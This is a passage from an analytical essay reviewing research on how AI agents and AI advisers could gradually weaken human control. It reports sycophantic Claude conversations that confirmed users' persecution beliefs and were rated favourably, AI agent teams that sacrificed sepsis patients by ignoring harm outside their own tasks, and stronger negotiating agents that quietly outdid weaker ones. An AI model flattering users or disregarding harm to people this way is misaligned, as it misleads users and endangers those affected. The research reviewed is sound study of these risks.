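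Similar agents can also make mistakes because they reason alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents based on GPT models choose between roads after a routing tip. When one added sentence warned that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty, and the average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

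This differs from the trap that Alexander described. On his polluted lake, an owner who ran a filter while others polluted lost money, but any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. A better adviser would have told its user to switch. The experiment is stronger evidence against assuming that errors are independent, as Critch's calculations about a million operations do. If millions of people use copies of a few models, one mistaken forecast can mislead all of them. Models from two other families shifted in the same direction but didn't all end up on one road, so using a wider variety of models might help.

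*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports a similar problem with a scarce resource. Seven small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Making the agents more sophisticated worsened the overload when there was little room and nearly eliminated it when there was plenty. The largest model had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that scarcity matters than of how today's models would behave.

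### Teams in which nobody feels responsible

People may lose control of institutions even if all the AI systems inside them work for the same principal. Kulveit and colleagues had argued that a system can drift even while its parts follow their instructions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined a small case by giving the same job to one Claude agent and to a team of nine copies. One copy, the project manager, divided the work among eight programmers.

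In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for two things, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it picked exactly the right ones, the average cost would be

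(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and a missed case meant a death.

The teams sacrificed more patients than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and between 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others.

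Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams. Averaged over the models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Among runs that were alike in these three respects, the difference fell to about 4 points, so the three behaviors account for

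(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84 percent

of the gap. This is a statistical association. A more cautious agent might both test more and treat more patients, in which case testing would get credit for the effects of caution. In the news task, the same behaviors explained part of the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve. With both measures, teams again did about as well as a single agent in the sepsis task. In the news task, teams did nearly as well, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

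Whether these teams were misaligned depends on the definition, as it did in Critch and Christiano's argument over the automated chief executive. A programmer agent that finishes its own part and ignores dying patients is following its instructions, but it's hard to say it is trying to do what the hospital wants. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that rewrites other people's work unasked may also be dangerous.

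The experiment makes it plausible that a ministry could buy a well-behaved AI system, run a hundred copies of it and get worse decisions than it got from one. It also suggests that the ministry could largely prevent this by making one copy responsible for the whole group. No manager can appoint a safety lead for an entire economy, although a government can give that job to a regulator. All the tested models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported both this study and *Worse Together*. The evidence on AI teams would be stronger if more of it came from people without ties to the company.

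### Unequal representatives

Greenblatt expected people with AI representatives to keep roughly their share of influence, but this outcome depends on the representatives being about equally good. In December 2025, Anthropic used a small market to test what happens when some representatives are better than others.

For one week, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes how Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then made deals in four parallel markets, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods. Every agent ran on Opus in two of the markets, while some ran on Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model,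 in the other two. The stronger agents got better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't realize they were getting worse deals.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes the same pattern in simulated consumer markets. When a seller's agent was more capable than the buyer's, the buyer did worse than when the two were equal. The losses per purchase were small, but small losses add up if they keep recurring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker agent makes a woman's wealth grow 3 percent less each year than everyone else's. After 23 years she has

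0.97^23 ≈ 0.50

or half of her original share, even though her agent never betrayed her.

These experiments weaken the claim that an agent that represents them honestly is enough for ordinary people. If companies and governments keep the best models, as Duvenaud expects, a user with a faithful but weaker agent would get worse deals and still be satisfied with it. The results don't show that everyone would lose, since each bad deal for one person was a good deal for another. A week of trading among colleagues also can't show whether the losers would find out in time and switch agents, or whether competition would make good agents affordable for everyone.

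### What users want from AI

Davidson's most convincing story against his own position began with customers who dislike AI that tells them hard truths. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about this from an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and their co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had helped write the 2025 paper.

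They counted a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mainly looked for conversations that could lead to such disempowerment. An AI model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for harm. On a test set, over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

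Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, the paper's assumed volume for a large chatbot, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use.

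In some of the worst cases, Claude told users that the government or their relatives really were persecuting them. In others, users asked Claude to write entire messages to a romantic partner, then sent them. Some later said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

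In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher proportion of positive ratings than average. The proportion was below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it was false. In a test with artificial prompts, Anthropic's model of human preferences, a type of model companies use to train AI systems, did little to encourage or discourage potentially harmful replies.

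This supports Davidson's premise that a company can please customers by telling them what they want to hear. It doesn't support his further claim that the powerful also end up without honest advisers, or show how people would have rated a more honest reply to the same question.

The proportion of worrying conversations in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal crises, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

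Even a perfect version of this study wouldn't measure gradual disempowerment. By the study's definition, a prisoner can be fully empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values, and so could every citizen of a country whose government had stopped responding to them. Conversely, a million people could each send a message they regret to a former partner without weakening any election. Sharma and colleagues describe the danger in the 2025 paper as more permanent and structural, but suggest an indirect link. If people who let AI think for them outperform those who don't, more and more important work may come to reflect values that nobody holds.

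Researchers have started to study how such effects could spread through a culture. At the July workshop, Tianyi Qiu spoke about a loop in which people's beliefs shape what a language model writes and its writing then shapes their beliefs, until a belief becomes fixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) includes simulations of this loop. In one, a language model plays a trusted authority and another plays a person who has been told that they are talking to a trusted authority. These simulations bear on the paper's claim that AI could take over the evolution of culture. They can show that such a loop is possible, but not how strong it is among real people, who also talk to their friends and can get tired of hearing the same opinion.

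### Measuring influence itself

None of these studies measures how much say people have over an economy or a state. One reason is that researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several formal definitions of a person's power to build an index of how much control that person loses to an AI adviser.

One definition, from work by Turner and colleagues, measures a person's power by how well she could do on average across many possible goals. This requires an assumption about how likely each goal is, and it counts luck as control. Someone who receives a huge dividend whatever she does gets a high score without controlling anything. Hanson's comfortable retirees would therefore count as powerful until their payments stopped.

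Another definition, called empowerment, measures how much her choice of action affects what happens next. In the simplest case, if a minister can reliably bring about any of n different outcomes, her empowerment in bits is

log₂ n

A minister who can choose among eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of control. If her ministry's AI system produces the same result whatever she orders, she has log₂ 1 = 0. The measure ignores whether she cares which outcome occurs, so she would also have 3 bits if she could choose only among eight colors of letterhead. A useful index has to count control over things that matter to the person, which again raises the question of what she really wants.

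Sahoo (2026) models institutions directly in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo argues that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow structural risks, and that this gradually removes people from real participation in decisions about resources. The model's parameters come from older research on other subjects, so it can illustrate how a ministry might lose the capacity to decide for itself, but it isn't evidence that any ministry is losing it.

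*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society to follow the trend as it happens, much as the 2025 paper had recommended. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing. Like most of the measures proposed in the 2025 paper, such figures may show only how much people use AI. To find out whether a ministry has lost control, someone could ask it to change a rule against its AI system's advice, and record whether the officials can still do it and how much time and money it takes.
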